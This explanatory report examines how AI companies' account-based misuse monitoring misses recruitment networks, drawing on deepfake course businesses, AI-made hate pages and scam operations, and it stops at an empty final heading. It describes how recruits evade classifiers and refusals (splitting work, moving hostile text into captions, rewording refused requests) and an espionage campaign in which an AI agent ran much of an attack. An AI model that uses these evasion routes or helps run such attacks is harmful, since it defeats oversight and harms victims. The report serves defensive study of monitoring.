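# Detecting AI misuse run through recruitment networks

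## How AI companies look for misuse, and why recruited groups are hard to see

Misuse monitoring is how AI companies find people who use their models to cause harm, for instance by writing malware or running scams. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, do this in broadly the same way. Software reads conversations as they happen, marks those that seem to break the rules, and keeps a tally for each account. When the tally looks bad enough, a person or another program examines the account more closely, and the company may then warn the holder or close the account. This report calls the approach account-based monitoring, because it judges misuse from what one account does and acts against that account.

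The method works well for a lone offender but much less well for a recruitment network, in which an organiser draws people in to carry out small parts of a harmful activity, usually from their own accounts. The organiser designs the activity, recruits for it and usually takes most of the money. A recruit may have come through a course, a job advert or an online community, and may spend the day writing friendly messages to strangers or making short videos. The recruit's account may look little worse than ordinary use, and the recruit may not know that the overall activity is harmful.

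### From a flagged message to a closed account

Detection begins with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, prompted or specially trained for the job, and each checks for one type of harm during the conversation, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). When a classifier flags possible harm, Anthropic can add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). OpenAI uses two stages for biological, chemical and cyber risks, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A fast classifier first decides whether a conversation touches on one of those subjects. If it does, a reasoning model determines which kind of threat the reply falls under, if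 any, and blocks high-risk replies.

Companies then use the scores on conversations to score accounts. Microsoft describes its method most explicitly. For each customer, its system weighs how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its safety rules) count as a sign of intent and raise the score. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement from Anthropic, describes the same idea more briefly. The company tracks violations by user and by customer, and set thresholds trigger automated action and review.

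Companies then review the flagged material, and people do only some of that review. At Microsoft, an AI model checks a sample by default, and an employee steps in when the model's confidence is too low. At OpenAI, trained staff read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Microsoft responds to abuse by emailing the customer and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem. OpenAI can add monitoring, apply stricter blocking, withdraw access to the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

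Small teams of investigators work alongside these systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how its own team detects concerning activity, studies what the person did and by what methods, and works out who is behind it "where the evidence allows". The team then bans the accounts involved, uses what it learned to improve classifiers and policies, and sometimes shares it with governments or other companies. For recruited groups, detection and banning matter most. Detection draws on outside partners and public sources as well as Anthropic's own tools, which helps because recruiting mostly happens outside the AI service, where the adverts and courses are. But an organiser who leaves all the prompting to recruits may have no account to ban.

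### What the published figures count

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 690,000 in the first half of that year (Anthropic, 2025). Banned users filed 52,000 appeals in the later period, and the company reversed 1,700 bans. These totals do not show how many people or groups were behind the accounts. A thousand banned accounts could belong to one scammer, a thousand unrelated users, or a thousand recruits working for one organiser.

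The appeals also don't show how often the company bans an account wrongly. There was roughly one appeal for every 28 bans, and nobody knows how many of the users who didn't appeal had broken the rules, didn't care, or thought an appeal was pointless.

A more detailed study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also counts by account. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts, and the company's investigators found the rest. The three Anthropic researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, producing 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential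 impact. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues treat each account as one "actor". That is a reasonable shortcut for a study of attack techniques, but it means readers can't work out from the 832 accounts how many separate operations there were. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger set of banned ones because they had enough detail about each to map its techniques, so an account that did one small, routine part of a larger job would have been less likely to be included.

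The highest-scoring actor, a suspected state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic had exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The operation differed in how its operators had chained the steps together, with an AI agent carrying out much of the attack by itself. Listing each account's techniques did not reveal this. Such a list should miss even more when an organiser links the steps in their head, or in a chat group that the AI company never sees.

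### Three arrangements that look alike from outside

A burst of similar activity from several hundred accounts can come from one operator with many fake accounts, an organisation with staff, or an organiser with independent recruits. Investigators rely on linking signals to tell these apart. These are details that connect accounts, such as a shared payment card, device, referral code, prompt template or posting time. Each arrangement tends to leave different signals, but they can only show which arrangement is more likely, and a careful operator can hide many of them.

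**One operator, many accounts.** One operator registers, pays for and runs every account, so the same cards, devices and network addresses tend to recur, and the accounts often appear in batches. The prompts may resemble one another because one script writes them. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind, and a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught it only about 20% of the time. There are no recruits, so what they know is not an issue. Existing rules fit this case. OpenAI bans other accounts of the same user and tries to stop that person from opening new ones.

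**An organisation with staff** can leave shared traces across its accounts because its employees work together. They may use one office network, keep the same hours, paste in the same internal documents and charge the cost to one company card. They generally know who they work for, even if junior employees know only a small part of the plan. One employee's chats can also expose the whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a banned ChatGPT account, linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, whose activity revealed a large and well-resourced programme of covert influence operations against critics and foreign opponents. OpenAI could see the programme without linking hundreds of accounts, because the user had put details of the organisation's work into the chat.

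**An organiser with independent recruits.** Most of those traces disappear. Recruits have their own names, cards, phones and home connections, and each account belongs to a real person, so it will pass checks for fake accounts. The remaining traces come mostly from the organiser's instructions, such as a prompt template copied from a course handout, a referral code, or a rush of activity shortly after a message to the group. Other links, such as the bank account that collects the fees, may be in records held by someone else. The rule about a user's other accounts does not help either, because each recruit is a different user.

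Real groups do not always fit one type. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several clusters of criminals suspected of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private. The clusters seemed to work separately, with their own tools and routines. Anthropic linked them because they had similar approaches and objectives, progressing from harvesting passwords and access keys to extortion. This is weaker evidence of a connection than a shared card, because strangers who learned from the same sources may also work alike.

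The ShinyHunters affiliates almost certainly knew they were stealing. Recruits elsewhere vary much more in what they know. Some understand the whole scheme, some know they are bending a rule but not what the work is for, and some believe they have an ordinary job. What recruits know affects what a monitor can detect. Microsoft's scoring gives weight to intent, as shown by repeated jailbreak attempts, but a recruit who thinks the task is legitimate has no reason to try a jailbreak. Guru and colleagues added the parts of their risk score together instead of multiplying them, so that an account with no clear intent could still score for the harm it might enable. They had in mind an inexperienced user who accidentally makes a dangerous program. The same reasoning would cover an unwitting recruit, provided that the recruit's own share of the work looked harmful enough to score.

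### Why a lower threshold does not help

Two measures of how well a monitor works are its recall, the share of real misuse it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of innocent activity it wrongly flags. A monitor can do well on both and still be useless for finding a small group in a large population.

Suppose an AI company has 10 million ordinary accounts, and an organiser has recruited 400 people with one account each. All 400 look mildly suspicious to the classifiers. So do 2% of the ordinary accounts, because their holders write crime novels, study computer security or send a lot of pushy sales emails. The suspicious pool then holds 200,000 innocent accounts and 400 recruits:

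400 ÷ 200,400 ≈ 0.2%

If the company sets its threshold low enough to catch every recruit, recall is 100% and the false-positive rate is 2%, but only about one flagged account in 500 belongs to a recruit. Before any flag, the odds that an account belongs to a recruit are 1 to 25,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, here 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50, which raises them to 1 to 500. To reach even odds and still catch every recruit, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate to 0.004%.

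Raising the threshold also fails, because the recruits are only mildly suspicious and drop out of the pool, while novelists whose accounts look more alarming stay in. Human review does not solve the problem. Reviewing the pool at ten minutes an account would take 33,400 hours, or about 20 people working for a year, and a recruit's account would look only mildly suspicious to the reviewer too.

A signal that links the recruits' accounts can make them much easier to find. Suppose all 400 recruits signed up with the same referral code, one in 10,000 ordinary accounts also has it, and having the code is unrelated to looking suspicious. About 20 of the 200,000 innocent accounts in the pool will then have the code, so a search for suspicious accounts with it returns 420, of which 400 are recruits. The assumption that the code and suspicion are unrelated is the weak point, because innocent people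 also do similar things for shared reasons, as students do when they have the same assignment. The company must also know which code to look for among the many thousands of things that accounts have in common.

Flagging 200,000 innocent people would do real damage. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and treats its false alarms as an ethical matter. In its tests, monitors flagged a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline anyway. In a live service, these users would be interrupted or have a person read an exchange that was going to end harmlessly. OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in fields where the same knowledge serves attack and defence, and it warns customers in *Path to Astra* (2026) that safety checks will sometimes pause legitimate work.

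### Looking beyond the single conversation

The companies know that some harm is visible only in aggregate. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with false clicks. A classifier that scores each request will not distinguish the two. The Anthropic researchers therefore had a model summarise every interaction, then summarise hundreds of those summaries together to show the overall pattern. Human raters judged 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm.

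Combining interactions addresses harm spread over many requests, but it does much less about harm spread over many people because, as Sumers and colleagues note, they typically combined the interactions of a single user. OpenAI's recent changes have a similar limit. The company has improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations and widened the context its monitors use for high-risk users. But an account must first be rated high-risk, and a mildly suspicious recruit would probably never receive that rating.

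Privacy rules also make recruited groups harder to see. Microsoft keeps the prompts it stores for human review logically separate for each customer's resource, and its reviewers retrieve them by individual request. This protects customers' data but makes it harder for a reviewer to notice that several customers are doing the same thing.

The alternative is cross-account monitoring, which judges misuse from the combined activity of several accounts. Anthropic already does some of this. According to the company, its Clio system groups conversations from many users by topic, and its investigators compare unusual spikes in activity with normal use, check internal data against outside reports, and watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. Anthropic calls this intelligence work a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses. Investigators may have to rely mostly on this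 work to find recruited groups, since the forum where an organiser advertises can be easier to find than any of the accounts that answer the advert.

Five questions are most useful for comparing cases of this kind. The first is who holds the accounts, which determines whether a search for fake or duplicate accounts could work. The second is what the recruits know, which affects both the traces they leave and how they should be treated. The third is what links the accounts, which determines whether the AI company could have found the network from its own records. The fourth is who found the network (the company, a journalist, a victim or the police), which shows whether the company detected it itself. The fifth is what anyone did in response, and to whom, which matters because an organiser who loses 400 recruits to bans can advertise for 400 more.

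## Courses that teach people to profit from harmful AI content

An organiser can recruit strangers without hiring them by selling a course that teaches a way to make money. The students carry out the method from their own accounts. Because they pay for the lessons, the seller profits even from those who never earn anything.

These courses teach two trades. In the first, students use AI to make sexual images from photographs of real women, and sell the images. In the second, students fill Facebook pages with AI-made posts against migrants and Muslims, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays them for the attention the posts attract. A single student can do real harm alone in either trade, but the organiser brings in more people and teaches them a shared method, which makes their work look alike.

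### AI ModelForge and CreatorCore

The business of running fake "AI influencer" accounts was already busy in 2024, when the technology news site 404 Media described it in *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*. Its reporters reviewed more than 1,000 Instagram accounts of women who do not exist. The operators had taken videos of real models and adult performers, replaced the faces with AI-generated ones, and added links to dating sites and paid subscription pages. The reporters also found several guides to "AI pimping" and chat channels where operators traded tips, so teaching was already part of the business. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech had compiled a list of about 900 of the accounts and thought he could easily have found 900 more if Instagram had not restricted the account he was using to collect them.

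The performers lost income as well as control of their videos. One of them, Elaina St James, told the reporters that her monthly views, previously between one and five million, had fallen below one million, though she acknowledged that changes to Instagram's ranking might have contributed.

A lawsuit in Maricopa County, Arizona, describes a more organised version. Three women in their early twenties are suing Jackson Webb, Beau Schultz and several others over a course business called AI ModelForge and an image generator called CreatorCore. Most of what follows comes from Perez Hesano and Brand's *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, which the women's lawyers wrote. The plaintiffs still have to prove its allegations.

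The plaintiffs allege that Webb and Schultz spent about three years making AI copies of real women from the women's social media photographs and selling sexual images of the copies. In 2025 the two men began teaching the method. Their courses, called "Blueprints", cost $24.95 a month or $69.97 once on Whop, and $48 a month on Skool. Both sites host paid courses and communities. One version is a 14-day plan whose last lesson promises to take students to $10,000 a month.

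The lessons direct students to CreatorCore, which charges $29.95 a month, or $69.99 or $129.99 for plans that allow nudity. Students also receive a referral code for Fanvue, a subscription site where they can sell the images. The founders earn money when students join Fanvue, and can also collect from the same students for the lessons and CreatorCore.

By 2 August 2025, according to the complaint, CreatorCore had more than 8,000 subscribers, who had made over 500,000 images and videos from photographs of more than 20,000 women and girls. If all 8,000 were paying at once, the subscriptions alone would have brought in:

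8,000 × $29.95 ≈ $240,000 a month on the cheapest plan

8,000 × $129.99 ≈ $1.04 million a month on the dearest

The real figure could be lower than either, because some subscribers had probably lapsed and the founders had to pay for every image their customers generated.

Much less is known about what the students earned. According to the adverts, a single AI model brought in $13,200 in her first 45 days, or $199,000 in three months. The course material put the founders' earnings from AI influencers at over $4 million. All of these figures helped to sell subscriptions. The plaintiffs give no figure for a typical student. Research into pyramid schemes is a better source on how income is spread among recruits.

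These students would struggle to claim they did not know what they were joining, since one advert read "You found the most unethical way to make money online". Some students seem to have become recruiters too. The plaintiffs believe one subscriber used their images to promote the business on nine Instagram accounts, four of which had CreatorCore's name in the handle. In all, they count more than 50 accounts spreading the same advertising.

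The three plaintiffs learned of the viral posts in July 2025, when people who knew them recognised their faces. One video had over 16 million views. One of the women, a personal assistant who also waited tables, says in Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) that she had used Instagram to share her life with the people closest to her.

These three were unusually likely to find out, because the founders used their likenesses to advertise the business. A woman whose photographs one student had used for one small account would be much less likely to. Nick Brand, the plaintiffs' lawyer, says in Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026) that most victims learn only after someone they know has seen the images. The buyers also lost money. They believed they were chatting with a real woman, but the messages often came from a chatbot,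 and some buyers spent more than $10,000.

### A vendor between the students and the model

According to the complaint, CreatorCore used AI models hosted by Features & Labels (fal), which sells software developers access to image and video models, rather than running its own. Businesses like CreatorCore, which buy access to a model and resell it inside their own product, are often called tool vendors. The models were named Bytedance and WAN, and the plaintiffs could not tell whether the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba operated them or fal only used the names. So two companies, CreatorCore and fal, may have stood between a student and the people who built the model.

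By August 2025, the average CreatorCore subscriber had made about 60 images and videos, using photographs of two or three women. An account with so little activity would rarely stand out to a monitor. But fal's customer was CreatorCore, which was generating 500,000 images and videos every 30 days. The students' activity was therefore combined in one very large account, the kind that account-based monitoring handles best.

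Even a close review of that account would not show whether the people depicted had consented, because a request to depict the person in a photograph looks the same whether the photograph shows the user, a paid model or a stranger. Instead of judging each image, the provider can ask the vendor how it checks consent, and cut off the vendor if its checks are inadequate. The plaintiffs allege that the founders chose fal because it had no safeguards against sexual images of women who had not agreed to them. If that is right, the problem at fal was a lack of rules, which better detection would not have fixed.

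CreatorCore was in the best position to see individual students because it had their accounts, payments and uploaded photographs. AI providers often rely on vendors to police their own users for this reason, but here the vendor was the organiser, and its income depended on the misuse.

According to the plaintiffs, the payment company Stripe noticed the business before any AI company did. They believe Stripe looked more closely in the summer of 2025, after CreatorCore's transactions passed a certain volume, and discovered that the tool was making explicit images of real women. Stripe told the founders to remove that feature or lose its services. The founders left Stripe, at a cost of $150,000. Ten other processors turned them down before Phyziro, a Texas company, accepted them.

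CreatorCore shut down during its search for a payment processor, because it would have had to pay fal for images while collecting nothing from subscribers. So payment companies stopped thousands of recruits at once without identifying any of them, but only until one processor accepted CreatorCore. Stripe's trigger was crude, since any growing business would reach it, but it worked because someone then asked what the business sold.

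Complaints about individual posts achieved less. The plaintiffs asked Instagram to remove the posts and accounts that used their likenesses. On 6 November 2025 Instagram suspended one of Schultz's accounts, then restored it within hours with the posts still up. The US Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to post nonconsensual intimate images and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. As Axios points out, most such laws leave it to victims to find and report the material, so they help a woman least when she doesn't know that a copy of her exists.

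The lawsuit names the founders, fal, Phyziro, and the people behind particular accounts, many of whom the plaintiffs can identify only by username. The thousands of students are harder to identify than the organisers and their suppliers, who have registered companies and addresses.

### Facebook pages that sell outrage

The second trade needs no special tool. In March 2026, the week after war broke out between the US and Iran, an AI-generated video showed the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Islamic dress, praising "violent Muslim immigrants". It got about 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. Reporters traced it to a devout Muslim in Pakistan, whom they interviewed for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026). "Slop" means cheap, mass-produced AI content.

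His Facebook page, Britain Today, had 192,000 followers, and he said he earned around $1,500 a month from it. He had paid other creators to teach him how to make money from Facebook and had watched free lessons on YouTube. He now had his own students, whom he said he taught for free. He was therefore both a teacher and, in a sense, a recruit, and no single organiser ran the whole chain.

He told the reporters, in Urdu, that his English was poor and that he had not looked at the videos' content. They doubted him because the pictures alone gave plenty of clues about the message. But he deleted many of the posts after they contacted him, and he also ran pages of Quran verses, so he hardly believed the message. Investigators would not find a political motive in a student like this.

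The income came from Meta, whose content monetisation tool, released in October 2024, pays selected creators according to engagement, including angry comments, as well as views and plays. Meta's rules list inflammatory treatment of immigration among the subjects that may earn less, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, found in *Hate for profit* (2025) that the rule was poorly enforced. Teachers noticed the opportunity early, under an older Facebook bonus scheme. One showed viewers a page of AI-generated images of starving children and told them that Facebook paid $100 for every 1,000 likes, as 404 Media reported in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*.

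The best-known teacher is Geeth Sooriyapura, a Sri Lankan who runs a YouTube channel called With Soori Academy. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) reports that he advises students to target countries with many active Facebook users and post about divisive political subjects, using ChatGPT and Grok (the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI) to produce the content. He also gives tips on making a page look as if it comes from the country it is about. ISD studied the academy's lessons, which presented politics as the subject most likely to spread quickly and promised that AI-made clips would go viral up to ten times faster than other content. Sooriyapura said he targeted "old people … because they are the ones who don't like immigrants".

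Sooriyapura claims to have earned $300,000 from a network of pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He sells lessons in earning money, so he may have chosen a large number to advertise them. As a rough check, at the Pakistani creator's figure of $1,500 per page per month, earning $300,000 would take 200 months with one page, or ten months with 20 pages. That total is plausible for someone with a share in dozens of pages, but unrealistic for a typical student with one or two.

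### Working out who runs the pages

ISD, working with the Bureau, connected 128 Facebook pages and groups to a network based in Sri Lanka. Together they had about 1.6 million followers and members, and their ten most popular posts drew 45 million views. Most of the pages and groups were new or had recently changed subject. One page had belonged to a Mexican church before it started publishing AI-generated posts against migrants.

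The analysts started with a few pages they had found while monitoring hate speech, then examined pages that followed them, commented alongside them or ran a group with them. They looked for features that unrelated pages would be unlikely to share. Many of the pages used near-identical advertising text, and many gave false British addresses, wrote "fallow" for "follow", or had registered as "gaming video creators". The academy's videos provided a firmer link because they showed specific pages from the network on screen.

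That ties those pages to the academy. It is weaker evidence about the other pages, because students who take the same lessons will make similar pages even if nobody directs them. The shared misspellings could come from one person, or from many people copying one handout. There is some evidence that someone was directing the work, though. On 13 September 2025, the day of a large anti-migrant rally in Britain, the Sri Lankan operator used his personal Facebook page to ask collaborators who managed the "UK pages" to report how many people they were reaching. A teacher might ask that out of interest, but it sounds more like a manager's request.

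Tamil Guardian linked the 128 pages and groups to Sooriyapura and students at his academy, while IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* attributed them all to him. The difference matters because Meta could remove all 128 together as duplicates if they were his, but if some belonged to his students, removing only his would leave theirs in place.

The same uncertainty arose in April 2026, when DeSmog found 13 Facebook pages and groups posting AI-made images about British oil and fuel prices, at least four of them managed from Sri Lanka. Sooriyapura had shown one of the pages during a lesson, but he denied responsibility for the accounts. He may be telling the truth, since a teacher can show a page that a student made or one that he admires. Facebook removed all 13 when DeSmog identified them, but similar pages soon appeared.

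Names and locations can mislead as well. Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026) reports that BBC journalists used Meta's public transparency tools to trace a page called Britain Today to Sri Lanka. The Britain Today page that the Bureau described belonged to the man in Pakistan. Two people may have picked the same generic name, or one page may have had administrators in both countries. An investigator who merged the two cases because of their shared name and subject could easily link people who don't know each other.

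A much larger network was made public in November 2026, based on a different kind of public record. *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes at least 500 Facebook pages, with 2.8 million followers, that posed as American newsrooms. The pages sent readers to 39 websites that earned money by selling ad space through Google, so the researchers could examine website records as well as Facebook's data. Facebook disclosed administrators' locations for 119 of the pages, and 56 of those had at least one administrator in Cambodia. Only eight of the websites had public information on their owners' location, and all eight listed the Cambodian province of Siem Reap. The researchers could retrieve registration dates for 33 of the websites, which were all registered within about eleven months of one another.

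Shared websites are stronger evidence of a common business than shared slogans, because somebody has to own the site and collect the advertising money. But the location data covered fewer than a quarter of the pages and gave only a province, which isn't enough to identify a person. The records make a single business more likely, but they don't show how many people worked in it or whether some of them had joined as students.

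### What the AI companies could see

None of these investigators had access to an AI company's records, and the records probably would not have helped much at the start. The most popular AI-made image in the Sri Lankan network showed soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, and 123,000 people liked it. The hostile part was the caption, which asked whether readers wanted the military to "secure the borders". A user can add a caption on Facebook, so the image generator may have received only a request for soldiers on a cliff. Some of the network's images were openly hateful and a classifier should have caught them, but a student whose request is refused can ask for a milder image and put the hostile message in the caption.

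The work also passes through several companies. In the YouTube lesson that the Pakistani creator sent to the Bureau, the teacher used Google's Gemini to look up the news, a ByteDance video editor to turn it into a clip, and OpenAI's ChatGPT to make the thumbnail. Google would have seen someone reading about current events, and OpenAI someone who wanted an illustration. Even if OpenAI compared all its accounts, it would find many people making thumbnails. The creator also reposted real protest footage copied from other platforms, a step that involved no AI company.

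Most of what connects the students to one another, or to their teacher, is in other companies' records or in plain view on the internet:

| What connects the students | Where it shows | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons and course pages | Whop, Skool, YouTube | Anyone, sometimes for a fee |
| Repeated advert wording and the same women's faces | Instagram and TikTok | Anyone |
| Fanvue referral code | Fanvue's sign-up records | Fanvue, and those who hand out the code |
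| List of paying subscribers | CreatorCore's records | The organisers, and their payment processor in part |
| Payments to page owners | Meta's records | Meta |
| Countries where a page's administrators are | Facebook's transparency panel | Anyone, for some pages |
| Prompts copied from a lesson | The AI company's logs | The AI company, though a vendor may hide which student sent them |

Meta can see more of the Facebook trade than anyone else. It knows who administers each page and where the page's payments go, and shared bank details would help to separate one man's pages from those of his students. Meta was also earning advertising revenue from the same posts. It told the Bureau that it had removed the Pakistani creator's accounts for breaking its rules, but it did so after the reporters had flagged them and his posts had gained millions of views.

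An AI company can use the outside information fairly cheaply by taking the course. AI ModelForge's lessons cost less than $25 for a month, and many Facebook lessons are free. The plaintiffs allege that the Blueprints include example prompts for students to use. An investigator could search the company's logs for wording from the lessons, starting from a known harmful source instead of looking for unexplained similarities among millions of accounts. In the CreatorCore case, the matches would all lead to one vendor's account, which is enough to act against the vendor. In the Facebook case, they would lead to individual students, at least until the teacher changed the wording.

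Much of what the Facebook courses teach is ordinary marketing, so matches from their lessons would need careful handling. The Pakistani creator's pages of Quran verses may have used the same skills as Britain Today, and some pages in the Sri Lankan network occasionally posted in favour of immigration. A search for a lesson's prompts would find students who use them to advertise a bakery as well as students who use them to spread hatred. Before acting against any of them, the company would have to check what each student published, usually by looking at Facebook.

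## Scam operations whose workers and victims are both recruited

Some online scams recruit both their victims and their workers. Victims often start by answering what looks like a job offer, and some go on to bring in their friends. The workers who write the messages may also have answered a job advert, and many of them are not free to leave. OpenAI has described two operations of this kind, both probably run from Cambodia. It reported on the first, which it named Operation "Wrong Number", in June 2025, and on the second, centred on the city of Poipet, on 31 July 2026.

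### How a task scam works

"Wrong Number" was mainly a task scam, which offers pay for trivial online work and then demands money before the worker can collect it. Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026), in *Anansi*, studied such scams by playing the victim. Their system answered recruiters with AI-written messages, signed up for the jobs and asked where to send the money. Over ten months it tried to contact 7,028 phone numbers and got replies from 1,901. The usual sequence was:

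1. A stranger sends a text, claims to recruit for a known company such as Target or Amazon, and offers $250 to $500 a day for an hour or so of remote work.
2. If the target replies, the recruiter asks a few questions and passes them to a "trainer" on WhatsApp or Telegram, with a referral code.
3. The target uses the code to register on a fake website and completes 20 to 40 tasks, such as rating products. A dashboard shows the earnings growing, and the scammers often pay out $3 to $15 of real money.
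4. When the target tries to withdraw the rest, the site demands a deposit in cryptocurrency. The scammers return the first small deposits with a "profit", then ask for $100, $300, and $800 or more over the following weeks or months.
5. They ask for one last large payment and disappear.

People keep paying into task scams because they believe they are protecting money they have already earned, according to *Paying to get paid* (2024) from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC estimated that it received about 20,000 reports of these scams in the first half of 2024, compared with 5,000 in all of 2023. The estimates come from a sample of job-scam reports, and most victims never report, so the figures are a better guide to the trend than to the total number of victims.

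Pitumpe and Rahmati traced about $12.3 million to 354 of the scammers' cryptocurrency wallets, and five of those wallets had received roughly half of it. This suggests that a few organisers were behind a large number of recruiters, though separate crews might share a wallet. Wallets are also hard to use for linking scams because the scammers keep changing them. One scammer told the researchers that each address was valid for 30 minutes. The scammers changed their wording less often, and one opening message appeared 600 times with only the recruiter's name and the brand altered.

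### Operation "Wrong Number"

The users of the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned generated text in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate a target's messages into Chinese and their own Chinese replies into the target's language. Some also used it to write opening messages, one of which went to a batch of apparently random British phone numbers. People who replied were directed to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram.

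The network offered more than $5 for liking one TikTok video. OpenAI's investigators found sellers charging less than $10 for a thousand likes, so the supposed employer was offering over 500 times the market price.

OpenAI divides scams like this into three stages, which it calls the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact. The zing stirs up an emotion that makes the target easier to manipulate, in this case enthusiasm about easy money. Mentors mixed instructions about tasks with talk of bonuses, and one user asked ChatGPT to invent a group conversation in which people discussed their earnings. The sting takes the target's money, in this case through a joining deposit of several hundred dollars, a "handling fee", or a cryptocurrency purchase that the target had to send to an unnamed merchant for later repayment.

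The stages are useful to an investigator because they leave different traces. Pings are the easiest to recognise because their offers are absurd, but they were a small part of what these accounts produced. The zing accounted for much more text and is harder to recognise, since a translated message of encouragement looks like any other. The WhatsApp message that welcomed new targets between these two stages did not seem to come from ChatGPT, presumably because it was the same for everyone and the scammers could paste it.

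The employers' names linked the accounts. Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co (LSSC) came up repeatedly in separate conversations, and OpenAI judged the operation to be highly centralised. It could not say how many people had paid, but some certainly had, because it saw "employees" demanding refunds. It also found real people on social media defending the companies.

### From victim to recruiter

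The mentors encouraged targets to recruit others, sometimes by hosting a dinner. The returns LSSC offered its investors help explain why people agreed. The company claimed to run a scooter-sharing business and encouraged people to lease electric scooters at several levels of investment, promising from $30 to nearly $3,900 a day. Africa Uncensored's *How a fake scooter company used AI to defraud African migrants* (2025) describes a factory worker in the United States, with family in Kenya, who invested $15,000.

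The scooter investment scheme had no scooters, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025), which says the invitation to invest often came from a friend or acquaintance. The Watonga Republican's *Pyramid Scheme Dressed as Scooter Investment* reports that investors could earn bonuses based on what their own recruits put in, and that individuals reported losing between $1,000 and $55,000.

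Later, investors had a more desperate reason to recruit, which was to recover their own savings. A Floridian who lost $18,000 told the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a consumer organisation, that the company had encouraged investors to "invite more people to participate so the company could pay us". Someone in that position probably still half believes in the business. Several people who promoted LSSC online, rented shopfronts for it or filed its incorporation papers said that it had duped them too, according to NBC News' *The electric scooter sharing scam that fleeced millions of dollars from Americans*.

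These recruits had little in common with the accounts OpenAI banned. They used their own names, approached people who trusted them, and didn't need a chatbot. If one of them had asked ChatGPT for help with an invitation, the request would have looked like any small investor's sales pitch. OpenAI could therefore ban the translators' accounts without stopping the recruits from inviting their friends and relatives.

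LSSC carried on for a while. On 4 July 2025, some weeks after OpenAI's report, *Warning against* (2025), from Quebec's financial regulator, the AMF, listed eight websites and seven other business names for it. The Floridian dated the end of most payouts to about 11 July. There is no evidence that the bans hastened this, and a scheme that pays old members with new members' money eventually runs short anyway. It is also unclear how much of LSSC the banned accounts ran. OpenAI established only that Chinese-speaking users, probably in Cambodia, were writing messages in the company's name.

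### The lead from WhatsApp

The Poipet investigation began with a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). WhatsApp was well placed to notice the operation because it carries many of the conversations between scammers and targets. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) explains that scammers move people from one service to another so that no company sees the whole scam. WhatsApp banned 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, including some that the centres had not yet used.

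In "Wrong Number", one of the random British numbers the scammers texted belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The company does not say whether that text started the inquiry, but it gave the team the scam's exact wording and a way to follow it onto WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes another Cambodian operation that later texted an OpenAI investigator, who could then watch a WhatsApp group in which half a dozen "investors" chatted about their trades. The scammers had written all the investors' messages and translated them from Chinese in a single block.

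An AI company could collect scam scripts without waiting for such a text, by replying to messages that scammers had sent to other people. Pitumpe and Rahmati did this, and the scammers carried on as if nothing were odd. The company could then search its logs for the scripts, much as it could search for prompts from a course.

A provider searching for a scam script would have to interpret the matches carefully, because targets may also paste in a suspicious message to check it. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. If that ratio held for a particular script, up to three-quarters of the matches would come from people trying not to become victims. What the user asks for helps to separate the two groups, since a scammer asks for the message to be written or translated for sending, while a target asks whether it is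 genuine.

### What the office paperwork gave away

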